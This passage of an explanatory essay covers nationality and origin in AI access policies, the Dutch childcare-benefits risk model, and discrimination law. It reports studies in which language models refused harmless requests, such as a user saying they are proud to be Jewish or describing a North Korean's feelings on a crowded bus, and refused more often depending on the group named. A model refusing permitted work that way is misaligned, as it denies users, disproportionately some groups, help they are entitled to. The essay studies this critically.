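Anthropic gives two examples of why it is hard to separate good from bad uses of biology. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse, and they have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A bioterrorist who hides their purpose might therefore write the same request as a vaccine researcher.

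A better classifier can't distinguish between two people who send identical requests, because any system that reads only the requests has to give them the same score. The provider can refuse both people, answer both, or find out something about them.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows the third option at work. A user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. Security staff need such an exploit to check that a repair has worked, but a criminal could use it to break into unrepaired sites. GPT-5.5 refuses by default but writes the exploit for a user whom OpenAI has vetted. If the vetted user then asks to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for a smaller group of approved users, goes ahead. The flaw is the same in each case, but OpenAI's decisions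 depend on who the users are, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission.

OpenAI reports that with its normal safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completes 2.4 percent of tasks that involve writing a demonstration exploit, compared with 92 percent for vetted users with Daybreak Blue access. Those users still face limits, and in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent even with Daybreak Blue.

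The other large American laboratories do much the same. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable cybersecurity configurations for vetted users. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to let life-science professionals use models of Mythos 5's class for research. Until then, most biologists had to use weaker models.

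A programme like this differs from a ban on G because it gives access to people who would otherwise be refused. A job is also better evidence about a particular request than a passport. Someone who repairs hospital networks has an obvious reason to ask for an exploit, and her employer can confirm that she has permission to use it. She also chose her job, and OpenAI reviews each application instead of admitting everyone with that job title.

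But the vetting relies on generalisations too. OpenAI trusts a bank's security team partly because people in such teams seldom attack anyone, and an employee with a grudge would benefit from that trust. Turning away someone trustworthy is probably a more common mistake. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" among the things the company considers. Cisco will find that easier to demonstrate than a freelancer who looks after the computers of three village clinics, although the clinics may need the help more. Individuals can at least apply for the cybersecurity programme, but OpenAI describes its biology programme as one for organisations, so a competent biologist who is between jobs may have no way to get access.

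Vetting by institution burdens people who lack an employer the provider recognises, which is easier to justify than the ban on G, a trait people can't change, because an employer can answer for what its staff do. The justification also depends on who can get such a job. If a country has few universities or security firms that an American company has heard of, a rule about institutions will exclude most of that country's researchers even though it doesn't mention the country.

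OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra say that the company is taking steps to restrict trusted access for "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions", but they don't name the countries. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a security engineer in one of those places could still qualify by proving her identity, her employer and her permission to test a system. If she can't, OpenAI will refuse her the exploit because of where she is, even though it asks for evidence that was supposed to make such a rule unnecessary.

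## Evidence that nationality enters individual scores

OpenAI reviews applicants for its cybersecurity programme individually but may still turn some away because of where they are. The Dutch tax authority made group membership part of the individual review itself. Its software scored each application for childcare benefits, and for at least two and a half years it could give parents a higher risk score because they were not Dutch citizens.

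### How the Dutch model worked

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96 percent for families on low incomes, and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards. Parents who received too much have to repay the excess. In 2013 the tax authority's benefits office began using a "risk classification model" to decide which applications its staff should check.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the office developed the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. Each of several dozen risk factors could add points to an application's score. An application scored higher the more it resembled earlier incorrect ones.

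The model scored every application in a given month and sent the 100 highest-scoring ones to an employee, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority's (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) decision to fine the finance minister. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The model counted dual nationals as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

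A few points can decide whether an application is checked, because the office checks only the top 100. Suppose two mothers submit applications that are identical except for citizenship. Each has 40 points before citizenship is counted, and the cutoff that month is 41. If lacking Dutch citizenship adds two points, the office checks the foreign mother's application and automatically approves the Dutch mother's.

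The employee who reviewed an application did not know why it had scored highly, and so could not discount points added for nationality. Selection itself cost families money, because the office suspended payments while it investigated. A missing signature was enough for it to demand back everything a family had received. When parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it presumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them repay in instalments. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

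The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, because the answer to the citizenship question could change a parent's score.

### What the data protection authority found

The authority accepted that the office needed some information about nationality, because parents qualify for the benefit only if they are Dutch or live in the Netherlands lawfully. But citizenship alone is a poor proxy for this condition. The authority suggested a more precise indicator based on whether the applicant has Dutch nationality, an EU nationality and registration with a Dutch municipality, or another nationality and a valid residence permit. A Polish father registered in Utrecht and a Ghanaian mother with a valid permit would both pass, and neither would get extra points.

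The authority found the citizenship factor unnecessary because this better indicator was available. It also found the factor discriminatory, since the office had no objective justification for treating foreign parents differently. The minister accepted both findings.

The office also used nationality to search for fraud outside the model. In 2014, after an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, it requested data on every Ghanaian national who had applied since the start of 2013. The authority counted 6,074 of them (Amnesty gives 6,047). That is at least 39 other people for each person under suspicion, close to the ratio of 35 to one in Ringle's wartime estimate. The office ran a similar search on 363 Bulgarians. Both searches could include people who were also Dutch citizens. The office believed that shared nationality was a useful sign of organised fraud, but the authority found nothing in the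 office's search records to support this.

The €2.75 million fine, imposed in November 2021, covered the model, the searches, and the office's storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The data protection authority set it high partly because the tax authority had misled it. In July 2017 the tax authority's director-general said that nationality was not a criterion for selecting parents for extra checks, and the head of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019. Parents had even less chance than the regulator of finding out how the score worked.

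The news agency AP (2022) reported a separate €3.7 million fine over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of whom the tax authority had wrongly labelled as fraudsters.

### How many families were harmed

A parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The state then offered each parent it had wronged at least €30,000. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), an official progress report, states that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025. The government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each.

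That count may be much too high. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven sources who had been closely involved in assessing claims said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. That would leave fewer than 24,000 real victims. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible minister conceded that the reports had rightly raised questions in parliament.

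However, the official count covers only parents. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, three members of parliament (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026) cite a court ruling published on 25 November 2026 that holds the state liable for harm to the children of one of these parents.

The citizenship factor can explain only a small part of any of these totals. At 100 applications a month, the model selected about 3,100 in the 31 months when it is known to have used citizenship, and many of those would have scored highly anyway. Most of the harm came from how harshly the office treated people once it suspected them, and the office also had other ways of finding suspects. Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. To find out how many families the citizenship factor affected, someone would have to rerun each month's scores without it and see which applications dropped out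 of the top 100.

Denmark has used nationality similarly. Fortune (2024) describes a model that uses it to look for people who have moved abroad while still collecting benefits. According to Amnesty, 90 percent of the cases officials opened because of the model were not fraud. That 10 percent precision may be tolerable if investigations are brief and polite. But we cannot tell from this figure whether nationality made the model better or worse. Someone would also have to run this model without nationality to find out.

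### Does a chatbot treat users differently by origin?

A language model has no table of points that an auditor can read, so researchers send it prompts that mention different countries and count how often it refuses. A prompt might present an Iranian asking for help with a physics problem, someone in Canada asking for a joke about Iranians, or a novelist asking the model to play an Iranian character. A study of the jokes or the characters cannot establish how the model treats an Iranian who asks for help with physics.

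Few studies test whether models treat users differently by origin. In the best known, from 2024, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11 percent of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with under 4 percent without a biography. Those figures don't separate origin from education and language, but the researchers also compared users from the United States, Iran and China with the same level of education, and Claude 3 Opus gave Iranians less accurate answers.

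These results are out of date because the companies have replaced all three models several times. Nobody seems to have published the same test on current models, although it would cost very little to run.

### Requests about a people or a country

Much more research concerns what users ask about. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups, 21 of them nationalities, into each of 800 abusive requests. One request was for an essay on why members of the named group should not hold important jobs at technology firms. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024.

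In all three models, Americans, Canadians and French people were among the targets that drew the fewest refusals. Mexicans were among the three nationalities that drew the most in every model. The rest of the ranking varied by model. GPT-4o also refused often when the target was Chinese or Iranian, and Llama did so when the target was Ethiopian or Congolese.

Since the requests were abusive, refusing them protects the people they target, so the models protected Mexicans more than the French. The experiment is good evidence that changing only the nationality named in a prompt can change a safety decision, but it is not evidence that the models distrusted Mexican users.

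Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, also tested harmless prompts, where any refusal is a mistake. Their May 2026 audit covers 21 models that anyone can download. They collected 7.1 million answers to four sets of test prompts and had two of the 21 models classify them. In ToxiGen, the set they used to compare groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused an average of 8.6 percent of harmless prompts, but 16.3 percent of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those that mentioned Latinos.

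Llama 3 8B declined to respond to one harmless prompt, in which the user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. People often mention their own group, so a model that is too sensitive to a group's name will make more mistakes with members of that group, even if it has no other information about its users.

Comparing raw refusal rates can be misleading, because the test prompts about one group may be more toxic than those about another. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of toxic prompts and 5 percent of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 70 percent of the prompts about group A are toxic but only 30 percent of those about group B, the model will refuse 43.5 percent of the prompts about A and 21.5 percent of those about B. It looks biased, but it treats both groups identically. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving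 every group the same mix of prompts:

adjusted refusal rate = (refusal rate on toxic prompts × share of all prompts that are toxic) + (refusal rate on harmless prompts × share of all prompts that are harmless)

If half of all prompts are toxic, the adjusted rate in the example is 32.5 percent for both groups. The correction was small in the real data, at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. A provider comparing its ban rates by country would need a similar correction, because users in one country may send harmful requests more often than users in another.

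Across the 21 models in the audit, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). The audit therefore gives little support to a provider who defends uneven refusals as necessary for safety. On one set of prompts, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7 percent of the harmless ones and complied with 11.7 percent of the harmful ones. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese model, the rates were 0.8 percent and 0.16 percent.

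Refusals about a country's politics can have a different cause. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate safety from censorship. They wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half covered subjects that are sensitive in China, set both there and in other countries, including the United States, France and Israel. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

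They then replaced each prompt with a bland question about whether the model could answer questions on the same topics. They counted a refusal of the bland version as censorship, since that version contained no harmful request. If a model refused 20 percent of the original prompts and 5 percent of the bland ones, three quarters of its refusals would have depended on the wording and a quarter on the topic. Most of the models showed some censorship by this measure. Qwen 2.5, for example, refused a question that is sensitive in China but answered the equivalent question about France.

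The likely explanation is the law where Qwen's developer is based, not suspicion of Chinese users. But the effect can still fall mainly on them, because people in China are more likely than others to ask about Chinese politics.

### Playing a person from a country

In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues told four models to adopt the identity of a person from one of 110 countries. They then described an event, such as a fight with one's parents, and asked which emotion the person would feel. With 7,665 events and three wordings of the instruction, each model got about 2.5 million prompts.

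Llama 3.2 3B refused 5.98 percent of the prompts when the person came from the Asia-Pacific region and between 3.3 and 3.8 percent for the other regions. A few countries, including North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Afghanistan, accounted for a disproportionate share of the refusals. The model refused even to describe how a North Korean would feel getting into a crowded bus. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B almost never refused, and GPT-4o mini never did.

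A crowded bus is harmless in any country, so North Korea's name must have triggered the refusal. But Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, and the other three models did not refuse the same prompts. Models may also respond differently to a user who asks them to impersonate a North Korean than to one who grew up in Pyongyang and lives in Seoul.

All these experiments used models that are now well behind the best ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal patterns stayed fairly stable across generations of the Llama and Qwen families, which is some reason to think that old biases persist, but they add that their data cannot establish whether this stability will continue. The experiments also measured only model refusals, which are much less serious than account flags or bans.

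### How a classifier can learn nationality without being told it

A provider can't keep nationality out of its scores just by leaving out the nationality field. During training, a classifier gives weight to whatever separates harmful examples from harmless ones, and a user's language, dialect, topics and name can all reveal something about where they come from.

Suppose a provider's investigators have concentrated on Chinese laboratories, so 80 percent of the harmful examples in its training data are in Simplified Chinese, compared with 2 percent of the harmless ones. If nothing else in the prompts accounts for the difference, the classifier will learn to multiply the odds of misuse by 40 when the text is in Chinese, which adds the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7, to the score. A request that would score −3 on its content alone, a 5 percent chance of being harmful, will score 0.7 in Chinese,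 a 67 percent chance. In any other language it will score about −4.6, a 1 percent chance, because the classifier also learns to lower the score when the text isn't in Chinese.

Dialect can have the same effect within one language. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers for offensive language were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as to flag other tweets. Names can also have this effect if most of the scam emails in the training data are signed with Nigerian names. Anthropic translates its training examples, which should weaken the link between language and harm but does little about names or topics.

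The Dutch office may have had this problem even after it removed the citizenship factor in October 2018. The model still used dozens of other factors, including the number of children, and some may have differed between Dutch and foreign families. Amnesty wants governments to ban nationality, ethnicity and all proxies for them from risk scores used to detect fraud or crime. A ban on nationality and ethnicity is easy to write, but extending it to every proxy would make it very hard to apply, because almost any fact about a person is correlated with origin to some degree. A provider can more realistically measure how much a proxy changes its decisions and whether the proxy improves them.

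### Why overall accuracy is not enough

A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat their innocent members very differently. In this invented example, each group sends 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 50 | 150 |
| Harmful requests missed | 150 | 50 |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 50 | 150 |
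| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The classifier makes 200 mistakes in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct. But it wrongly flags harmless requests from group B three times as often as those from group A. Because it is stricter with B, it also catches more of B's misuse, and it misses most of A's. A provider that reported only accuracy and precision would see no difference between the groups.

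### Testing for proxies

The most direct test uses matched prompts that differ only in the sign of origin. A provider might send 1,000 harmless cybersecurity questions twice, once from a network engineer in Toronto and once from one in Tehran. Suppose the classifier blocks 20 questions in both versions, 30 only in the Tehran version and 10 only in the Toronto version. If origin made no difference, the 40 questions blocked in only one version should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 450 such tests.

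It is difficult to change only the indication of a user's nationality in a test. Translating a request can alter its meaning, and the country can matter to the answer, for instance when someone asks whether they may legally import an encryption device. The provider should therefore test names, languages, dialects and stated locations separately, on questions for which the country is irrelevant.

Matched prompts are artificial, so the provider also needs false-positive rates for real traffic from each group. People who don't know a request's score or origin would have to judge whether it was harmless. Comparing the rates takes large samples, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 harmless requests produce only about ten wrong flags, too few to compare groups reliably. The provider also has to sort the requests by group, which it can do using language or approximate location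 while keeping both out of the score.

The provider can then remove a suspect feature, retrain the classifier and compare the results. If wrong flags in one group fall and the classifier catches as much misuse as before, the feature was adding wrong flags without helping to catch misuse. If the classifier catches less, the provider knows how much detection it would lose by removing the feature.

A classifier built on a language model has no single nationality field to delete, but the provider can mask names or balance the training data so that each language has the same proportion of harmful examples. Yadav and colleagues used a mathematical method called LEACE to erase political content from a model's internal representation of a prompt. They then checked whether a simple test could still tell political prompts from others, aiming for 50 percent accuracy, the level of chance. A provider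 could try the same with nationality, but erasing it could also remove information the classifier needs, so the provider would have to recheck both error rates.

Anthropic and OpenAI could run all these tests on their own classifiers. Outsiders can run only the matched prompts, which reveal refusals but not the account-level flags behind a ban. Anthropic publishes total bans and appeals but doesn't break them down by country or language, and no other large AI provider seems to publish such a breakdown either.

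## What discrimination law requires of AI providers

Laws in California, the rest of the United States and the European Union prohibit Anthropic and OpenAI from banning people because of their ancestry, but these laws differ and leave some important questions open. The U.S. Constitution by itself does not prohibit such bans. No American law appears to require either company to publish a breakdown of its bans by country or language.

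### Why Korematsu does not bind a company

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying people the equal protection of the laws. The Supreme Court has read a similar duty into the Fifth Amendment, which binds the federal government. Neither amendment binds a private company acting on its own, so Chief Justice Roberts's statement in Trump v. Hawaii that Korematsu was wrong from the start did not change how Anthropic may treat its customers.

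A private company's act sometimes counts as the government's. The Court listed some of the circumstances in Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019). One is that the company performs a function that traditionally only governments performed, such as running elections. Selling access to a language model is not such a function. Two others could matter to an AI provider: the government compels the company to act, or acts jointly with it.

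### When officials are behind a ban

In 1960, ten young Black people sat at the lunch counter of the Kress store in Greenville, South Carolina. The manager told them to leave, citing local custom and a city ordinance that required restaurants to separate the races, and the police arrested them when they stayed. In Peterson v. City of Greenville (1963), the Supreme Court reversed their trespass convictions. The Court held that because the city required the exclusion, it did not matter that the manager might have excluded them anyway.

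New Orleans had no such ordinance, but its mayor and police superintendent had announced that they would not permit sit-ins. The Supreme Court (1963) treated those announcements much like an ordinance in Lombard v. Louisiana, which it decided the same day.

Later decisions make it harder to hold a government responsible for a private decision. In Blum v. Yaretsky (1982), a case about nursing homes, the Court held that a government is responsible only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. Approving of the decision is not enough. Coercion can also be hard to prove. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), social media users blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts, but they lost because they could not show that officials rather than the platforms' own policies had caused the removals.

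In his letter of June 2026, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to keep foreign persons away from two models and threatened criminal penalties, so the exclusion was clearly the government's act. Anthropic's ownership rule was almost as clearly its own act. The company announced the rule itself and gave its own reasons, and sharing the government's worries about China does not make a company part of the government.

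OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 falls between the two. The government asked for it two weeks after using export controls against OpenAI's main rival, which made the request hard to refuse. But OpenAI restricted the model to a small group of partners, so the release raises little question of discrimination by nationality. If officials had asked for a ban on Chinese users in the same way, a court would have had to decide whether the request was really a threat.

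Even a user with a good argument that the government coerced an AI provider would usually have to sue the government rather than the provider. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in Sutton v. Providence St. Joseph Medical Center (1999) that a private employer does not become liable under the Constitution just because a law forced it to act. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official for allegedly pressuring insurers to drop the group because of its views.

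The Supreme Court held in 2020, in a case about overseas aid groups, that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. A Canadian student in Boston could therefore have challenged Lutnick's order on constitutional grounds, but one in Toronto could not.

### How closely courts examine a government rule

American judges examine some classifications much more closely than others. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's summary: strict scrutiny for race, colour and national origin, intermediate scrutiny for sex, and rational-basis review for "more prosaic grounds". Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Under rational-basis review, the rule needs only a plausible connection to a legitimate aim.

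A federal order barring people of Chinese ancestry from a model would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny because it would not be narrowly tailored. National security is a compelling purpose, but the order would cover millions of American citizens with no connection to the Chinese state, when providers could instead examine what users ask for. Strict scrutiny protects people only if judges insist on seeing the evidence, however. In Korematsu, Justice Black also promised "the most rigid scrutiny" in 1944, but then accepted the army's claims without insisting on evidence.

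For rules based on citizenship, the level of scrutiny depends on whether a state or the federal government makes them. When a state treats noncitizens worse, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did to state welfare rules in Graham v. Richardson (1971). Courts review federal rules on noncitizens much more leniently because the federal government controls immigration and foreign policy.

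On 1 June 1976, in Mathews v. Diaz, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that denied noncitizens part of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, unless they were permanent residents who had lived in the country for five years. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that, in matters of immigration and naturalization, "Congress regularly makes rules that would be unacceptable if applied to citizens". He did not ask whether five years was the right period, since any line would exclude some deserving people.

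Stevens also wrote the majority opinion in Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong, which the government lost by five votes to four. The Civil Service Commission, which ran federal hiring, barred noncitizens from nearly all civil service jobs. The government defended the rule as a bargaining chip in negotiations with other countries and an incentive for noncitizens to naturalise. Stevens replied that foreign policy and naturalisation were not the Commission's responsibility. Congress or the President might be able to impose such a rule for those reasons, but an agency responsible for efficient hiring could not rely on them. President Gerald Ford then issued an executive order barring noncitizens from the same jobs, and lower courts upheld it.

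Lutnick's order would probably survive the objection in Hampton, because keeping technology from foreign adversaries is part of the Commerce Department's work. But the deference in both cases depends on the official having the power he is using. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the order, argued that Lutnick lacked that power, which seems a stronger argument than one based on equal protection.

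### Ethnicity as one factor among several

The Supreme Court again considered ethnicity and individual suspicion in September 2025. That June, armed and masked immigration agents had begun raiding car washes, bus stops, farms and hardware shop car parks around Los Angeles, making nearly 2,800 arrests in about a month. Five people stopped by agents filed suit, as did several associations. In July, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong temporarily barred agents from stopping anyone based solely on four factors, alone or together: apparent ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a certain kind of place, and doing a certain kind of work.

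In *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025), a Supreme Court majority suspended the trial judge's order while the government appealed, but gave no reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his vote in an opinion that no other justice joined. He thought the plaintiffs probably could not seek an order about future stops, because they could not show that agents were likely to stop them again. He also thought the stops were probably lawful. An agent needs "reasonable suspicion" that someone is in the country illegally, which requires much less evidence than showing that this is more likely than not. He wrote that ethnicity alone could never be enough, but that under a 1975 precedent it could be a "relevant factor" along with others.

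Kavanaugh relied partly on a base rate. He said that about 2 million of the region's 20 million people, or 10 percent, are there illegally, and that many of them come from Mexico or Central America, speak little English and work in jobs that don't require papers.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, answered with the figure Kavanaugh had left out. About 9.4 million people in the district, nearly 47 percent of its population, are Hispanic or Latino. Even if all 2 million people there illegally were Latino, they would make up only 21 percent of the district's Latino population, so agents who stopped people for looking Latino would be wrong about four times in five.

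The other factors would raise that share, though probably by less than Kavanaugh thought. Sotomayor pointed out that ethnicity and language are "often intertwined", so an agent who counts both is largely counting the same thing twice. She also argued that low-wage work barely distinguishes the groups, because many citizens also do jobs such as washing cars.

The justices also disagreed about how much a mistaken stop harms a citizen. Kavanaugh described a short conversation, after which the citizen goes free. Agents found Jason Gavidia, a citizen, working on his car in a tow yard, and he told them three times that he was American. According to Sotomayor, they then pushed him against a fence, twisted his arm and kept his ID. Kavanaugh replied that the use of force was a separate issue, for which courts could provide separate remedies.

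The Court's unexplained suspension does not settle whether ethnicity may count. Kavanaugh seemed to step back that December, when he wrote in Trump v. Illinois, a case about sending the National Guard to Chicago, that officers "must not make interior immigration stops or arrests based on race or ethnicity". Epps (2025), in *More thoughts on Justice Kavanaugh's views on race*, considers whether the word "interior" could reconcile his two statements by letting ethnicity count only near the border. It might, since the 1975 case concerned the border area, but Epps remains puzzled. Los Angeles and Chicago are both arguably inside the border zone as immigration authorities define it.

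The case then went back to Frimpong, who had far more evidence by October 2026, including body-camera recordings, text messages and agents' testimony. In her *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2026), she found that the plaintiffs would probably prove a policy of stopping people "just because they look Latino", or look Latino and working class. Such a policy would violate both the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal treatment and the Fourth Amendment's limits on stops. Her new order covers seven counties but exempts ports of entry and checkpoints. *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026) reports that it requires agents to consider all the circumstances, and *Calif. judge cites 'mountain of evidence' ICE racially profiled Latinos*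 (Pinder, 2026) quotes her demand for an "individualized, particularized assessment".

The government argued that it trains agents to follow the law. *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Judge Frimpong said training could not outweigh the evidence of what agents did in practice. An AI company whose written policy ignores nationality should expect a similar answer from a court if its reviewers' messages show that they use nationality anyway. The order is preliminary, and the administration has appealed.

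### Section 1981

Congress has regulated private discrimination since the Civil Rights Act of 1866. Part of that act, now Section 1981 of the federal code, gives everyone within the jurisdiction of the United States the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The Supreme Court applied it to private schools in 1976, and in 1991 Congress wrote into the statute that it covers private discrimination. A user who accepts a provider's terms of service makes a contract, so Section 1981 very probably covers a refusal to open an account.

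"Race" in Section 1981 includes ancestry. In Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji (1987), a professor born in Iraq said a college had denied him tenure because he was an Arab. The college argued that the statute did not cover his claim because Arabs are white. The Court disagreed. It found that the Congress of 1866 had thought of Germans, Jews and Scandinavians as races, and concluded that the statute prohibits discrimination against people because of their "ancestry or ethnic characteristics". The statute does not cover discrimination based only on the country where someone was born, although ancestry and country of birth are often hard to separate.

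Section 1981 forbids only intentional discrimination, so a user cannot win by showing that a neutral rule falls mostly on one ethnic group. Since Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media (2020), a user who sues must also show that the company would have acted differently if she had been of another race, which will be hard if she has never seen her risk score.

It is disputed whether Section 1981 also forbids private companies to discriminate against noncitizens. The Supreme Court applied it to state laws against noncitizens in a 1948 case that began with the wartime exclusion. Torao Takahashi had fished off California since 1915. After the army removed him in 1942, the state stopped issuing fishing licenses to Japanese immigrants, and it later changed the wording of the ban to exclude any alien who could not become a citizen. The Court ordered the state to let Takahashi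 fish.

Courts disagree about whether Section 1981 stops private businesses, and not only governments like California's, from discriminating against noncitizens. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbours, ruled against an Indian citizen who had been refused a credit card by a bank, reasoning that the part of the old law that reached private parties covered only race. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in Anderson v. Conboy (1998) that Section 1981 does protect noncitizens from private discrimination. The Ninth Circuit leans the same way. In Rajaram v. Meta Platforms (2024), it let an American sue Meta for allegedly preferring cheaper foreign workers, reasoning that the statute forbids discrimination based on citizenship. The 1991 amendment supports the Second and Ninth Circuits, because it protects the same rights against private companies as against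 states.

A provider that bans only Russians could argue that it does not discriminate against noncitizens, since it serves Canadians, and that its rule concerns national origin, which Section 1981 does not cover. A banned Russian could answer that the statute compares her with white citizens, who have accounts, and not with Canadians. Her reading fits the statute's words better, but no appeals court seems to have applied it to such a ban. In any case, Section 1981 would not help the Russian who lost an account in New Zealand, who was not within the jurisdiction of the United States.

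### Public accommodations and the Unruh Act

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the best-known federal law on refusing customers, has little effect online. It forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in hotels, restaurants, petrol stations, theatres and similar places. A Muslim subscriber sued AOL under it in 2003 over harassment in chat rooms, and a federal court in Virginia held that a chat room is not a "place". Other courts have mostly agreed. Title II also doesn't list ordinary shops, so it might not cover even a provider that sold its services from one.

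California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is much broader. It covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and its list of protected traits includes race, ancestry and national origin. Since 2016 the list has also included citizenship, primary language and immigration status. The Act also protects people whom a business wrongly believes to have one of these traits, so a Korean American could sue a provider that banned her because it thought she was Chinese.

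Websites are business establishments under the Unruh Act. In White v. Square (2019), a bankruptcy lawyer visited a payment company's website intending to sign up, read that the terms of service excluded bankruptcy lawyers, and left. The California Supreme Court held that he could sue without first agreeing to those terms. Someone who reads that a chatbot is closed to citizens of her country would be in much the same position.

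A court can award at least $4,000 for each violation, even if the customer lost nothing. If a provider banned 1,000 Californians for being Chinese citizens, it could owe them $4 million or more.

The Unruh Act has gaps too. It protects people in California, so it does not help someone in Nevada or Auckland. Apart from disability cases, it generally requires intentional discrimination. It also allows a business to check immigration status and act on it where federal law requires this. Anthropic could therefore have refused a Canadian student at Stanford while Lutnick's order was in force. A provider that kept the same rule after he withdrew the order would have lost that defence. It could still argue that the rule served a legitimate security interest, but that argument is weak because the statute names citizenship as a protected characteristic.

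### Export controls and hiring

The Justice Department said in an April 2023 fact sheet that employers can't use export controls as a reason to hire only citizens, although companies sometimes say the controls leave them no choice but to prefer citizens. A separate provision of immigration law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green card holders. None of these people is a "foreign person" under the export rules, so the rules do not require an employer to treat them differently from one another.

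General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty that month to settle a case of this kind. As part of its export checks, the company had required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work. Most of them did not need to prove their nationality because their green cards already exempted them.

The department later sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and people with asylum, then dropped the case in February 2025 without a ruling on whether the company had broken the law. The statute has not changed, though administrations evidently differ in how strictly they enforce it.

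The hiring law covers jobs, so it does not protect customers. It also does not protect an engineer on a temporary visa from citizenship discrimination, which is why Anthropic could obey Lutnick's order in its own offices. But a provider that asks users for passports to comply with an export order could easily repeat General Motors' mistake.

### European Union law

The Race Equality Directive of 2000 binds private companies as well as governments and covers goods and services available to the public. It forbids direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of racial or ethnic origin. It also forbids indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, unless the neutral rule that causes it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A European user can therefore challenge a provider's rule for its effects, which an American user generally can't.

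The directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. A provider that refuses Chinese citizens therefore does not automatically discriminate by ethnicity, but it is not protected if it uses nationality as a pretext for ethnic discrimination.

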